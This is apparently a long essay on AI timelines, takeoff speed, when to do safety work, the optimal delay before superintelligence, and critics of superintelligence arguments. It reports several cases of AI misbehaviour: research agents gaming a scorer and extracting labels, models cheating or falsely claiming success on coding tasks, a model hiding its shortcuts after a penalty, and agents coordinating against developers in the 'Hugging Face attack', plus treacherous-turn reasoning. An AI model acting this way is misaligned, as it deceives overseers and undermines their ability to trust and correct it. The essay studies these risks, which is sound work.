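| Tests may not carry over | The next system is more like the last one | No safe test includes a real chance to take over |
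| Speed | Little, unless progress is also slow | Human decisions and physical defences may fall behind |
| Lead time | Warnings may come earlier | Some safeguards take longer to build than the warning allows |
| Disappearing opportunities | One party is less likely to pull far ahead suddenly | Dependence on AI and lasting rules still build up |
| Competition | More rivals may stay close together | The pressure to skip safety work, which may even increase |

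Gradual progress weakens the arguments about testing and having only one try the most, because developers can study many systems that are nearly as capable as the first dangerous one. These arguments still have some force, because a system's ability could rise smoothly past the point where a treacherous turn would succeed, without any visible change in its behaviour beforehand.

The other four arguments depend much less on a sudden jump. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* concludes that a slow takeoff is more likely to go well, but not safer in every respect. Capable AI would transform the economy and society well before it became superhuman, so people would have to deal with those changes while preparing for superintelligence. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* is more optimistic and argues that reaching AGI soon might be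 safest if progress stays gradual. People would have more experience with real systems but less time to prepare laws and institutions.

Warnings also help only if people act on them. Fortune (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, criticised the company's account of iterative deployment because he thought it leaned towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Early warnings are rarely that clear, so this standard would waste much of the time that gradual progress provides. OpenAI did pause access to its long-running model without waiting for a disaster. It had also written in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted. It would have to make that judgement while rivals were still releasing models, which is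 a reason to decide beforehand what evidence would be enough.

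## Which work must be done early, and which can be left to later AI?

Even if some safety work has to come before superintelligence, much of it may be better done later. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) calls the main reason to wait "nearsightedness". The further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take and how to prevent it. Someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer and then learn that another risk mattered more, that regulation would have worked better, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway.

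Ord weighed this against four reasons to work early. A movement heading in the wrong direction should change course as soon as possible. Skills, influence and well-run organisations are useful for longer if people acquire them sooner. Early work can also help a movement grow, and Ord thought an hour of recruiting could well lead to a hundred hours of later work. Finally, some research has "serial depth", meaning that its stages have to happen in order. Ord was least certain about this last reason, because examples from business suggested lead times of a couple of years at most.

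When Ord wrote this, the median expert in a recent survey gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and the most-cited researchers said 2050. He therefore assumed that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. He thought that over such a long period, early research on a specific danger could easily have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while work on growth or on choosing a direction could be worth ten times as much. He advised people to concentrate on growth, skills and direction for the next decade and do more direct research after that. He made an exception for early research that would show whether a danger was real or give the subject academic credibility.

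### When only a few years remain

The decade Ord had in mind is over, and many AI companies now expect automated research within a few years. This greatly weakens the argument for growth. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* reports that the effective altruism community, which has long worked on AI risk, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. At 15% a year, it would grow about 33-fold in 25 years but only 1.5-fold in three.

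Nearsightedness matters less too, because researchers can now study systems that may closely resemble the first dangerous ones. Serial depth matters more. If a project has five consecutive stages that each take a year, hiring more people won't get it done in three years.

A rough research note from Forethought compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Detailed plans that use existing techniques are most valuable in the 2027 scenario, while recruiting students and supporting junior politicians are mainly useful in the later ones. Experienced researchers and policymakers probably have the most influence over AI takeover risk if time is short. Funders may have more if there is a decade or so, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a hurry. Nobody knows which scenario is right, so the field needs a mixture of work suited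 to each.

### Leaving questions to later AI

The prospect of more capable AI is another reason to wait. In *Which questions can't we punt?* (2026), researchers at Forethought argue for a "just-in-time" approach to AI strategy, the study of how people should handle the arrival of advanced AI. They reason that people don't have time to answer all the open questions, and that AI will eventually make it possible to answer enormously more of them. Work done today might therefore turn out to be worth orders of magnitude less, unless somebody needs the answer sooner or the work helps AI take over this research.

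The post suggests focusing on the period until strategy research has 100 times its present capacity. Its guess is that this will take about five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15. It suggests mostly postponing work on laws for living alongside superintelligent agents, on deals for dividing up galaxies, and on aligning a superintelligence that suddenly appears in a world like today's. It suggests continuing work on whether weaker AI might seek power, how checks and balances will hold up as AI takes over more of society's work, and how to stop early AI systems from burying researchers in convincing but worthless output. Work on basic concepts would also continue, since AI may learn to answer questions in existing terms before it can devise better ones.

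Ord replied in a comment that the case for waiting depends on how likely the later work is. He assumed that the value of an extra hour on a question is inversely proportional to the total work done on it. If AI later does 100 times as much work as people can do now, an hour of today's work keeps only about 1% of its value. Let p be the probability that this happens, and suppose that otherwise no AI help arrives. The average value of today's hour, compared with a question that AI will never help with, is then

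(1 − p) + 0.01p.

This is about half if p is 50%, and about a tenth if p is 90%. On the same assumption, people should divide their effort between equally important questions in proportion to these values. For every 100 researchers on a question that AI will not help with, about 50 should work on a question with a 50% chance of being swamped by later work, and about 10 on one with a 90% chance. Some questions are also more than twice as important as others, so a 50% chance of later help is often not enough reason to switch to a different question. The prospect of later help should therefore change how much work each topic gets, but it doesn't justify dropping topics entirely.

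Ord finds it hard to be more than 90% sure that help will come in time. The best AI might be available only inside the companies that built it, ideas might need time to spread before anyone acts on them, and AI might become superb at engineering well before it is good at philosophy. One of the post's authors accepted the mathematics but thought the probability could exceed 90% for some questions. People living before the industrial revolution, for example, could have safely predicted that there would be far more capacity for thinking about space strategy by the time anyone went to the Moon. The disagreement matters a lot because at 99%, the value of today's work falls to about 2%. The formula also ignores how much influence people would have if the help never came. If they would have more than usual, early work is worth more than the formula suggests.

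### What aligned superintelligence could not fix

Some people would postpone everything except alignment. They argue that if superintelligence is misaligned, the other problems will not matter, and if it is aligned, it can solve them. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this argument for some problems. They think searching for new drugs by hand has limited value if AI will soon do it far better, and they see little need to prepare for advanced nanotechnology now.

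MacAskill and Moorhouse would not postpone work on a problem that arises before AI can help with it. For example, a small group might take over a country with the help of AI well short of superintelligence. They expect this danger to come earlier than an AI takeover, because the AI would be assisting people who already had some power. A later superintelligence could not restore the balance of power if the group controlled it.

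They also would not leave a problem to later AI if the opportunity to solve it will close before then. For instance, countries are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and these norms could affect how large a drone army each country builds later. Sometimes people can keep an opportunity open by delaying the problem itself. A temporary ban on sending probes to settle other stars would give people time to use superintelligence to decide how to govern space.

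Early work can also help people use AI sooner. Researchers can collect specialised data and define questions clearly. Governments can change procurement rules that would stop officials from using advanced AI in a crisis. Developers are already deciding whether AI advisers will flatter politicians or challenge them, and those decisions could shape the advice that superintelligence gives.

### A safety tax that changes with automation

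Safety work can more easily wait if the safety tax will be low later. Cotton-Barratt (2024) points out in *AI safety tax dynamics* that AI, unlike most technologies, affects its own safety tax. Better solar panels do little to speed up research, but AI will probably end up doing most of the research on both capability and safety.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company needs 12 months of capability research and three months of safety research to produce a new model. AI then makes capability research ten times as fast but safety research only twice as fast. The safety work now takes 1.5 months. In that time, a rival that skips the safety work makes as much progress as it used to make in 15 months, so the first company falls five times as far behind as before. If the two speedups were reversed, the safety work would take about nine days, and the rival would gain 18 days' worth of progress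 at the old pace.

Cotton-Barratt expects the safety tax to be highest for mild to moderate superintelligence. Systems about as capable as people would struggle to build an independent power base or a secret research laboratory. By the time superintelligence is very strong, earlier systems will probably have worked out much of the theory of alignment. In between, AI may be superhuman at some kinds of research and much weaker at others. It is likely to become superhuman at capability research before safety research, because capability research is easier to measure and good safety research may require philosophical competence that capability research does not.

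He is not very confident in this view. The Hugging Face attack showed that AI agents can already coordinate against their developers' wishes, although they came nowhere near building a power base. One commenter, Will Aldred, gave only a 30–40% chance that even an obedient superintelligence would be philosophically competent without a serious effort by its developers. Cotton-Barratt replied that alignment research requires competence only at factual questions whose answers nobody can yet test, and that developers can train for this on simple cases with known answers. His view implies that people should do political work early, so that countries and companies can devote a lot of extra resources to safety when it requires them, and should speed up the automation of safety research.

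### Can AI do alignment research?

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), tested this on a problem that resembles people supervising AI smarter than themselves. A small language model acts as teacher to a larger one. The teacher makes many mistakes, and the challenge is to train the student so that it does nearly as well as if it had learned from correct answers. The researchers measured success by the "performance gap recovered":

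PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct answers − teacher's score).

If the teacher scores 60% and the student would score 80% after training on correct answers, a PGR of 0.25 means the student scores 65%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the task of predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem in parallel, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings. Within five days, or 800 hours of combined work, they reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. They did better when each started from a different research direction, because otherwise they soon converged on a few similar ideas.

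The score of 0.97 probably overstates how well the agents did. They could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them tune their methods to the test. Some changed a single answer and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. On a coding task, they ignored both the teacher and the student and ran the programs to see which ones worked. Wen and colleagues had worked hard to prevent cheating, but none of them had predicted these tricks.

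The methods also did not always work in new settings. The best one worked in both mathematics and coding, while another worked in mathematics but failed in coding. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they implemented it poorly, and they tried only one version.

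The later study by Chen and colleagues, in which AI agents reduced ten known alignment failures, also compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop a method, and proposed ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. But the researchers could not test and improve their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

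These studies are good evidence that AI can already do useful alignment research when a program can score the result. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a more cautiously titled version of the second study, explains that benchmarks chosen in advance decided whether a fix worked, so the agents did not have to persuade a human judge. People still had to choose the benchmarks, and Wen and colleagues expect designing good tests to become the main bottleneck. Anthropic also says it did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

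### Checking work that people cannot judge

No benchmark can directly measure whether a superintelligence would turn against people if it had the chance. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that a plan in which each generation of AI helps to show that the next one is safe could fail catastrophically, even if none of the AIs doing the research is trying to sabotage it. Somebody has to judge what indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty, implies about a much more capable system. Human judgement on such questions is unreliable, and AI trained to satisfy human judges will tend to make the mistakes those judges miss.

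Combining many studies into one conclusion is also hard, because the studies may share a false assumption. As an invented example, suppose a system has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and ten independent studies, each with a 50% chance of exposing a dangerous system, all find no danger. The chance that the system is dangerous falls to about 0.02%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten studies rely on the same false assumption and would have found no danger either way, the remaining chance is about 2.5%, roughly a hundred times higher. More studies that share the assumption would barely reduce it. AI researchers that are copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions.

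Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes in AI research work to be harder to find than those in human work because they may not resemble human mistakes, because AI can produce more research than people can carefully review, and because its arguments may eventually be too difficult for anyone to follow. Current models already misrepresent their work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time.

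Most sciences eventually correct their errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", and physicists abandoned the idea after experiments and a better theory contradicted it. But a mistaken safety assessment could lead a company to release a misaligned system before anyone found the error.

Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions, both with unsolved problems. One is to train AI on research tasks that people can check and hope that it does equally well on tasks they can't. The other, known as scalable oversight, is to divide a difficult judgement into easier ones, for example by having two AI systems debate it. Researchers can test whether such methods lead non-experts to the right answers on questions that only experts could otherwise answer. This work has to come early because it determines how much of the later research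 people can safely hand over to AI.

### Leaving safety to the endgame

In *“Endgame Safety” for AGI*, the AI safety researcher Byrnes (2023) uses "endgame safety" to mean the work that remains when people are already experimenting with AI that could get irreversibly out of control. Some of this work is unavoidable, because nobody can check an AGI's source code for bugs before the code exists. But Byrnes rejects the argument that researchers should postpone today's work until the endgame because they will know more by then.

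They will also have much less time, since a less careful competitor may be close behind. Hiring ten times as many people does not make conceptual research ten times as fast, and a counterintuitive idea can take years to win broad acceptance. Early results can also influence developers' choice of which kind of AI to build. By the final stage of development, the only real solution to a problem might be to start again with a different design, which nobody would have time to do.

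Developers who see a failure in a real system may still not know how to fix it. Byrnes worried that they would apply a superficial fix that taught a deceptive system to hide its deception better. Google's accidental penalty had a similar effect in 2026. It made a model much less likely to mention its shortcuts, but the model did not take fewer of them.

Byrnes was writing mainly about human researchers, and automation weakens part of his argument. A company can copy an AI researcher without recruiting or training anyone, and the copies can try many ideas at once. But they can do little to shorten the time people need to understand a new idea, agree on it and change their institutions.

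Byrnes also opposes hurrying towards the endgame to start this work sooner. He compares that to having every safety researcher hibernate for several years instead of working through those years and continuing afterwards. One commenter argued that an earlier endgame might still be better. If only three companies have the best AI and one devotes it to safety, about a third of automated research might go to alignment. Two years later there might be eight such companies, and the share could have fallen to an eighth. This argument assumes that AI can do the difficult parts of alignment research, which experiments so far have not shown. The possible drop in share still suggests that companies should decide early how much of their automated research will go to safety.

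| Kind of work | Early or late? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for present and next-generation AI | Early | People need them before much stronger AI can help |
| Rules against seizures of power, and international agreements | Early | They take years, and the opportunity may close |
| Methods for checking AI's safety research | Early | They determine what people can safely hand over |
| Basic concepts of alignment | Early | They take time to develop and spread, and AI may be slow to master them |
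| Recruiting and training people | Early, but less valuable if time is short | The benefits build up over years |
| Fixing failures that have good benchmarks | Increasingly by AI | Agents already do this quickly and cheaply |
| Judging whether a much more capable system is safe | Late, using methods prepared early | The system does not exist yet, and mistakes may go unnoticed |
| Checking the final design and code of an AGI | Late | There is nothing to check yet |
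| Detailed laws for living with superintelligence | Mostly late | Later AI could probably do most of the analysis |
| Dividing up resources in space | Mostly late, except for early agreements that keep options open | Early claims could be hard to reverse |

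## How long a delay would be worth its cost?

If the safety work is unfinished when developers become able to build superintelligence, they must either take the risk or wait. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing, and an aligned superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. If it could prevent all of them, each year of delay would mean about 62 million preventable deaths.

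*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. The patient may be right to wait for a better surgeon, but could die in the meantime. The paper mostly favours short delays, which surprised many people who knew Bostrom for his warnings about extinction.

### Now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, he assumes, the average person has about 40 years left to live. With it, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%. A person who always faced that risk would live for another 1/0.0007 years on average, or roughly 1,400. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises average life expectancy when

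(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The threshold is so high because the assumed gain in lifespan is so large. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same calculation would give 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

The 97% is a break-even point, at which people would on average gain nothing from launching. It does not mean that they should accept such a risk if waiting would reduce it. It is also a risk of extinction, and Bostrom thinks some people might survive a misaligned superintelligence. He adds that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Most importantly, the analysis counts only people alive now, not future generations.

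### What waiting buys

In the next version of the model, safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but about 2.5% of people die each year before it happens. The best delay, in years, is

t = (1/r) · ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

Here p is the risk of launching today, and r is the rate at which that risk falls. The yearly death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before a successful launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero.

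Bostrom then adds discounting, which gives less weight to years further in the future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the distant centuries of a very long life count for almost nothing, so the now-or-never threshold falls from 97% to about 44% and the best delays get longer. Accounting for a better quality of life after the launch usually has the opposite effect. If life is twice as good, the threshold rises again to about 72%.

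The table shows the best delay if a launch today would have a 50% chance of killing everyone. The delays with discounting are from the appendix to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the other figures follow from its formulas.

| Yearly fall in risk | Best delay without discounting | Best delay at 3% discount | Risk remaining after the 3% delay | Best delay at 3% if later life is twice as good |
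|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 29.1 years | 37% | None |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 15% | 6.7 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3% | 3.2 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1% | 1.5 years |

If safety research halves the risk every year, the best delay is three or four years on any of these assumptions. If it removes only 1% of the risk each year, the best delay is either 29 years or none, depending on how people value their future. Choosing no delay in that case means accepting a 50% chance of extinction because waiting would barely reduce it. The best delay therefore depends heavily on the rate of safety progress, which nobody has measured.

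Most people are also more cautious than this calculation assumes. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Bostrom allows for this by valuing each extra year less the longer a life already is, which lengthens the best delays somewhat. The best launch date also varies from person to person, because people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable. Giving priority to the worst off therefore shortens the best delay.

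### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Safety research probably won't progress at a constant rate. Bostrom expects moderate progress until AGI exists, then weeks or months of very fast progress, because researchers can study the real system and use it to help with their work. Fast progress might continue for about another year before the easier problems run out.

Bostrom argues that a month of waiting is worth most just after developers have built AGI but before they deploy it widely, because safety work progresses quickly during that period. In many of his scenarios, the best pause at that point lasts between a few months and a few years. In some, it is even worth reaching AGI sooner to start this period earlier.

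This conclusion depends on the assumed burst of progress. Bostrom also models safety tests, and assumes that a system with a 90% chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 90% of the time, but a system planning a treacherous turn would try to pass them all. The model also places all AI risk at launch, so keeping an unreleased AGI in the laboratory adds no risk. The Hugging Face attack, which took place during an internal test, is a reason to doubt that assumption.

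Medical progress could justify a much longer wait. Suppose people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, even without AGI. Bostrom calculates that a 50-year delay would then carry a smaller risk of death than a ten-year delay does today.

### Who counts, and who decides?

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects strongly to the way Bostrom's paper leaves out future generations. Bostrom is open about this restriction, but Häggström thinks this lets him deny responsibility for reckless advice that politicians and AI companies may take from the paper. Bostrom replied to similar criticism in an online discussion that he would not endorse this view of ethics on its own, but that it may be part of a more plausible view and is therefore worth working out. He conceded that people might well quote the paper misleadingly.

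Bostrom also argued that governments come closer to serving their existing citizens than to caring equally about everyone who might ever live. One critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction as long as everyone now alive is happy. The critic is right that the calculation assumes such indifference. Another commenter suggested assuming instead that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, without discounting, this change lengthens the optimal delay from about 9 years to almost 20 and lowers the risk at launch from 19% to 6%.

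Someone who gave future generations equal weight might wait far longer. Bostrom notes that his 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste* showed that, on this view, even very long delays could be best if they made extinction less likely. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* disputes this use of the essay and argues for judging AI with the ordinary tools of policy analysis.

Häggström also complains that the paper replaces what people want with a measure of their well-being. He suspects most people would find it absurd to be asked whether they would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for a thousand-year life. Bostrom considers people's concern for their families but expects it to roughly cancel out, because grandparents may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake while younger people may want to hurry for their parents'. He agreed in the discussion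 that a wish for the world not to end would need a separate analysis.

Häggström's other main objection is that the paper does not mention consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk. Bostrom told another critic that in his surgery example the patient makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform whoever has to decide. But nobody could opt out of the launch of a superintelligence the way a patient can refuse surgery.

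Some commenters objected to the model's use of averages. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A launch that killed 97% of people and gave the remaining 3% another 1,400 years each would then pass the test, because the average would be 42 years, which is more than 40, but hardly anyone would accept such a launch. Others pointed out that the model treats death as the worst outcome, although a superintelligence, or the people who controlled it, could keep others in permanent servitude.

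Several people asked why the paper gives so little attention to other ways of avoiding death, such as longevity medicine or cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later). Bostrom agreed that progress in either would justify a longer delay. He doubted that many people would choose cryonics, and noted that longevity research has been slow. AI short of superintelligence might speed up that research, which he considered another reason to pause late.

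### Early or late in the final stretch?

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that at full speed this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk that people irreversibly lose control.

In Gan's model, a developer divides a growing supply of computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Danger comes both from running the current model and from moving to a stronger one, so waiting is itself risky. Let m be the safety knowledge that one month of pause adds, A the total danger still ahead, and w the monthly danger of keeping the current model running. A short pause reduces the overall risk if

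m · A > w.

At the start of the period, m · A is about 0.12 and w is about 0.002, so a pause is clearly worthwhile. Later, the current model is more dangerous and less danger remains to be prevented. If safety research continues at its usual share of computing power, a pause after month 15.9 increases the risk.

A late pause can be better than an early one if stronger models make safety research more productive, or if lessons from weak models go out of date. The extra protection it gives afterwards has to outweigh both the protection lost by not pausing sooner and any added danger during the pause. Gan compares 12-month pauses in which the computing power for capability research goes to safety research instead. Pausing at the start cuts the risk from 75% to 15%, and starting then is still best even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period. If half of the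 early knowledge also becomes useless along the way, the best time to pause is month 9.2, but the resulting 27% risk is only slightly lower than the 30% from an early pause.

Gan and Bostrom disagree less than this might suggest, because Gan's "early" pause begins when AI can already automate programming, which would be late in the development of AI as a whole. They mainly disagree about how dangerous it is to keep a powerful system while researchers study it.

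Gan also considers what a developer could do with a 12-month lead over its rivals. The developer spends the whole year using all its computing power for safety research. Its computing power doubles every six months, so it has four times as much by the end of the year. It can then repeat the original 18 months of development with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. The risk falls from 75% to 2%. Customers receive nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. With 7.5 months of safety research and some service to customers afterwards, they lose about 4% of that value and the risk is 8%.

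These results look good because Gan assumes that safety research is very productive. Each month of research at its usual share of computing power is assumed to remove 8.3% of all later danger, or about 64% a year. Gan chose this figure to fit another of the forecasters' guesses, that strict regulation could cut the risk from 75% to 40%. If the true productivity is less than 57% of the assumed value, no plan can both keep the monthly risk below Gan's limit (about 1.6% per company) and finish within the 12-month lead. If safety research achieves nothing, one of the rules Gan examines, which reserves minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety, would raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points because the slowdown would leave the world with dangerous models for longer.

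### Practical objections to a pause

Both models assume somebody can choose the date and carry out the plan. Bostrom lists fourteen ways a real pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. For example, a pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause again when it mattered.

Gan finds that a pause can reduce risk even if, as many fear, chips and algorithms keep improving during it and AI jumps ahead when it ends. In the 18-month scenario, a year's pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything, because the developer later spends less time with each dangerous model. But this assumes that a step to a stronger model is no more dangerous when it happens quickly. If it is more dangerous, the jump could be harmful. A developer could avoid the jump by resuming at the old pace and using the spare computing power for safety, as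 in Gan's 12-month plan, but competitors would have a reason to use all of theirs to advance faster. Cheaper hardware would also let more organisations build superintelligence, so McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, suggests slowing hardware progress as well.

Rivals might also carry on during a pause, in which case the leader can safely wait only as long as its lead lasts. Bostrom puts the current lead at a few months. He suggests that if the United States and China were level, both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres were idle. Secret projects could still break such an agreement, and a weakly enforced ban might leave development to the least cooperative countries.

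Delay also leaves people exposed to other dangers that an aligned superintelligence might prevent. McAleese guessed that each year of alignment research lowers the risk from AI by about one percentage point, starting from 50%. Natural disasters, nuclear war and climate change together add only about 0.003 points of existential risk a year, so on those figures alone a delay is clearly worthwhile. Other new technologies, such as engineered viruses, pose a larger combined risk, which McAleese puts at about 8% this century, using estimates by Toby Ord. Spread evenly, that is 0.08 points a year, still far less than the assumed benefit of waiting, though the danger could be concentrated in a few years. McAleese proposes slowing all of the most dangerous technologies together, which would require a lot of international cooperation. The comparison depends on the guess of one point a year, which is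 far more pessimistic about safety research than Gan's assumption.

Finally, governments could abuse the powers they need to enforce a pause. Bostrom warns that a strong system of control might push society towards totalitarianism. An exemption for national security could move AI development into the military, where there is less public oversight and a greater risk of a coup. A temporary ban might also become permanent. Bostrom finds a voluntary pause by the leading developer more attractive, because it needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. At present, though, such a pause could last only a few months. That might be enough if safety research cut the risk by 90% or more a year, but not if progress were much slower.

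## What do critics of the whole case say?

Models of when to launch or pause rest on the assumptions that superintelligence is possible and that people can usefully prepare for it. Many critics reject one or both. Their objections go further than Thorstad's, which are mainly about how fast AI could improve itself.

### Is superintelligence a coherent idea?

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that intelligence is always tied to a situation. A human brain is good at steering a human body through a human society, but he doubted that it would survive more than a few days in an octopus at the bottom of the sea. He added that much of what makes people capable lies outside their brains, in language, books and machines. He concluded that a better brain alone would achieve much less than believers in superintelligence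 expect.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence is many separate skills rather than a ladder that runs from mice through humans to machines. A squirrel that remembers where it buried thousands of acorns beats people at one of those skills. Without a single scale, "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has long argued that intelligence grows out of acting in the physical world, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubts that anyone can separate it from emotions, common sense and a body. If she is right, a machine could not be both brilliant at planning and absurdly literal about its goals.

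The stricter definition of superintelligence does not require ranking all minds on one line, which Kelly is right to say nobody can do. Genewein and colleagues compare an AI system with large groups of experts, one domain at a time. A system that outperformed the experts in nearly all domains would matter a great deal even if it were very bad at finding acorns, just as people have power over squirrels without matching their memory.

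Language models have no bodies, yet they now do some of the hardest intellectual work. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) reports that a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. This is strong evidence that mathematics does not require a body, though it is little evidence about whether nursing or plumbing does. Chollet's point about books may help explain the success, since the models learned from what civilisation had written down.

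The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a subtler version of the objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think the important question is who has power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and that people get most of their power from tools. Modern humans have nearly the same brains as their distant ancestors, but their tools would make them seem superintelligent to those ancestors. Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI one more tool, so in their view better AI makes its users more capable too. They see no useful sense in which AI could be more intelligent than people working with AI.

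This works only as long as the people contribute something. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess, a person teamed with a computer can hardly do better than to accept its moves. They expect few important tasks to be like that, because chance limits how well anyone can do at many of them, and skilled people are already close to that limit. As a test, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

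Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon automates its own development, replied that evolution never selected people for forecasting, so it would be odd if they had reached the limit of forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) answer in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they meant trained teams with simple software, not unaided brains. Their prediction allows for AI to match such teams, so only a clear and lasting lead would refute it. Human performance is not close to a limit in every field. In mathematics, for example, no team of people had proved the Riemann hypothesis in 167 years.

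### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, but they still expect it to change society profoundly over decades, as electricity did. Companies first have to turn a new AI method into products, then people have to learn to use them and organisations have to reorganise around them. Electric motors brought factories little benefit for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until owners redesigned whole buildings around production lines.

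Safety concerns slow adoption further. One company's tool for detecting sepsis did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool looked for antibiotics a doctor had already prescribed, which was no help in spotting sepsis before the doctor did. Adoption can also look faster than it is. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

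If effects arrive this slowly, people can respond to problems as they appear. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer limiting the damage from any shock (resilience) to keeping powerful AI in few hands (nonproliferation). Resilience includes stronger cybersecurity, early warning systems and giving defenders good AI tools. They argue that nonproliferation is almost impossible to enforce as training gets cheaper, and that it makes everybody depend on a few companies whose safeguards might fail.

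Critics also regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative, meaning that the true risk may be zero. In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, and further measurements then ruled out an impact. Research might similarly rule out the paperclip maximiser. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone gave a similar machine control of a factory.

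This is a good answer to the crude version of the scenario, but it doesn't work for a treacherous turn, because the system would pass every earlier test. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem" and point out that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to catch it. These are real advantages, but nobody knows whether they would be enough against a much more capable system.

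The Hugging Face attack is harder to fit into their account. They argue that AI's risks come from deployment, not development, but the agents attacked another company during an internal test, before any customer had adopted the main model involved. AI companies also adopt the systems they build faster than hospitals or factories do, so slow adoption elsewhere gives society little protection from accidents inside those companies.

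*What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) offers newer evidence of slow adoption. Narayanan's group tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability improved by only five to ten percentage points. A system that always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks is useful for those tasks, while one that might fail at any task 30% of the time needs constant checking. Narayanan also recalls Geoffrey Hinton's prediction a decade ago that AI would replace radiologists within five years, though there are more radiologists now than there were then.

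He separates four things that people often confuse: recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. Achieving one does not guarantee the others. A laboratory might automate its own research and still have to wait 10 to 15 years for clinical trials of a cancer drug. This is a strong reason to doubt instant cures but a weaker reason to doubt the danger, because an AI system does not need a clinical trial to attack a computer network.

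Narayanan now says that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. In a September 2026 note, he added that human control could break down in a closed loop, in which AI builds its successors without people. He considers such a loop a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a model uses. On this point he largely agrees with advocates of early preparation.

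Other critics of the framework accept most of its economics. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens grants that the labour market will probably still be recognisable in 2035, but thinks it matters more whether AI will change what it means to be human. Williams, who broadly sympathises with the sceptics, concludes that their best arguments concern the speed and scale of change, not its direction. Those arguments are reasons to expect slower and more uneven change.

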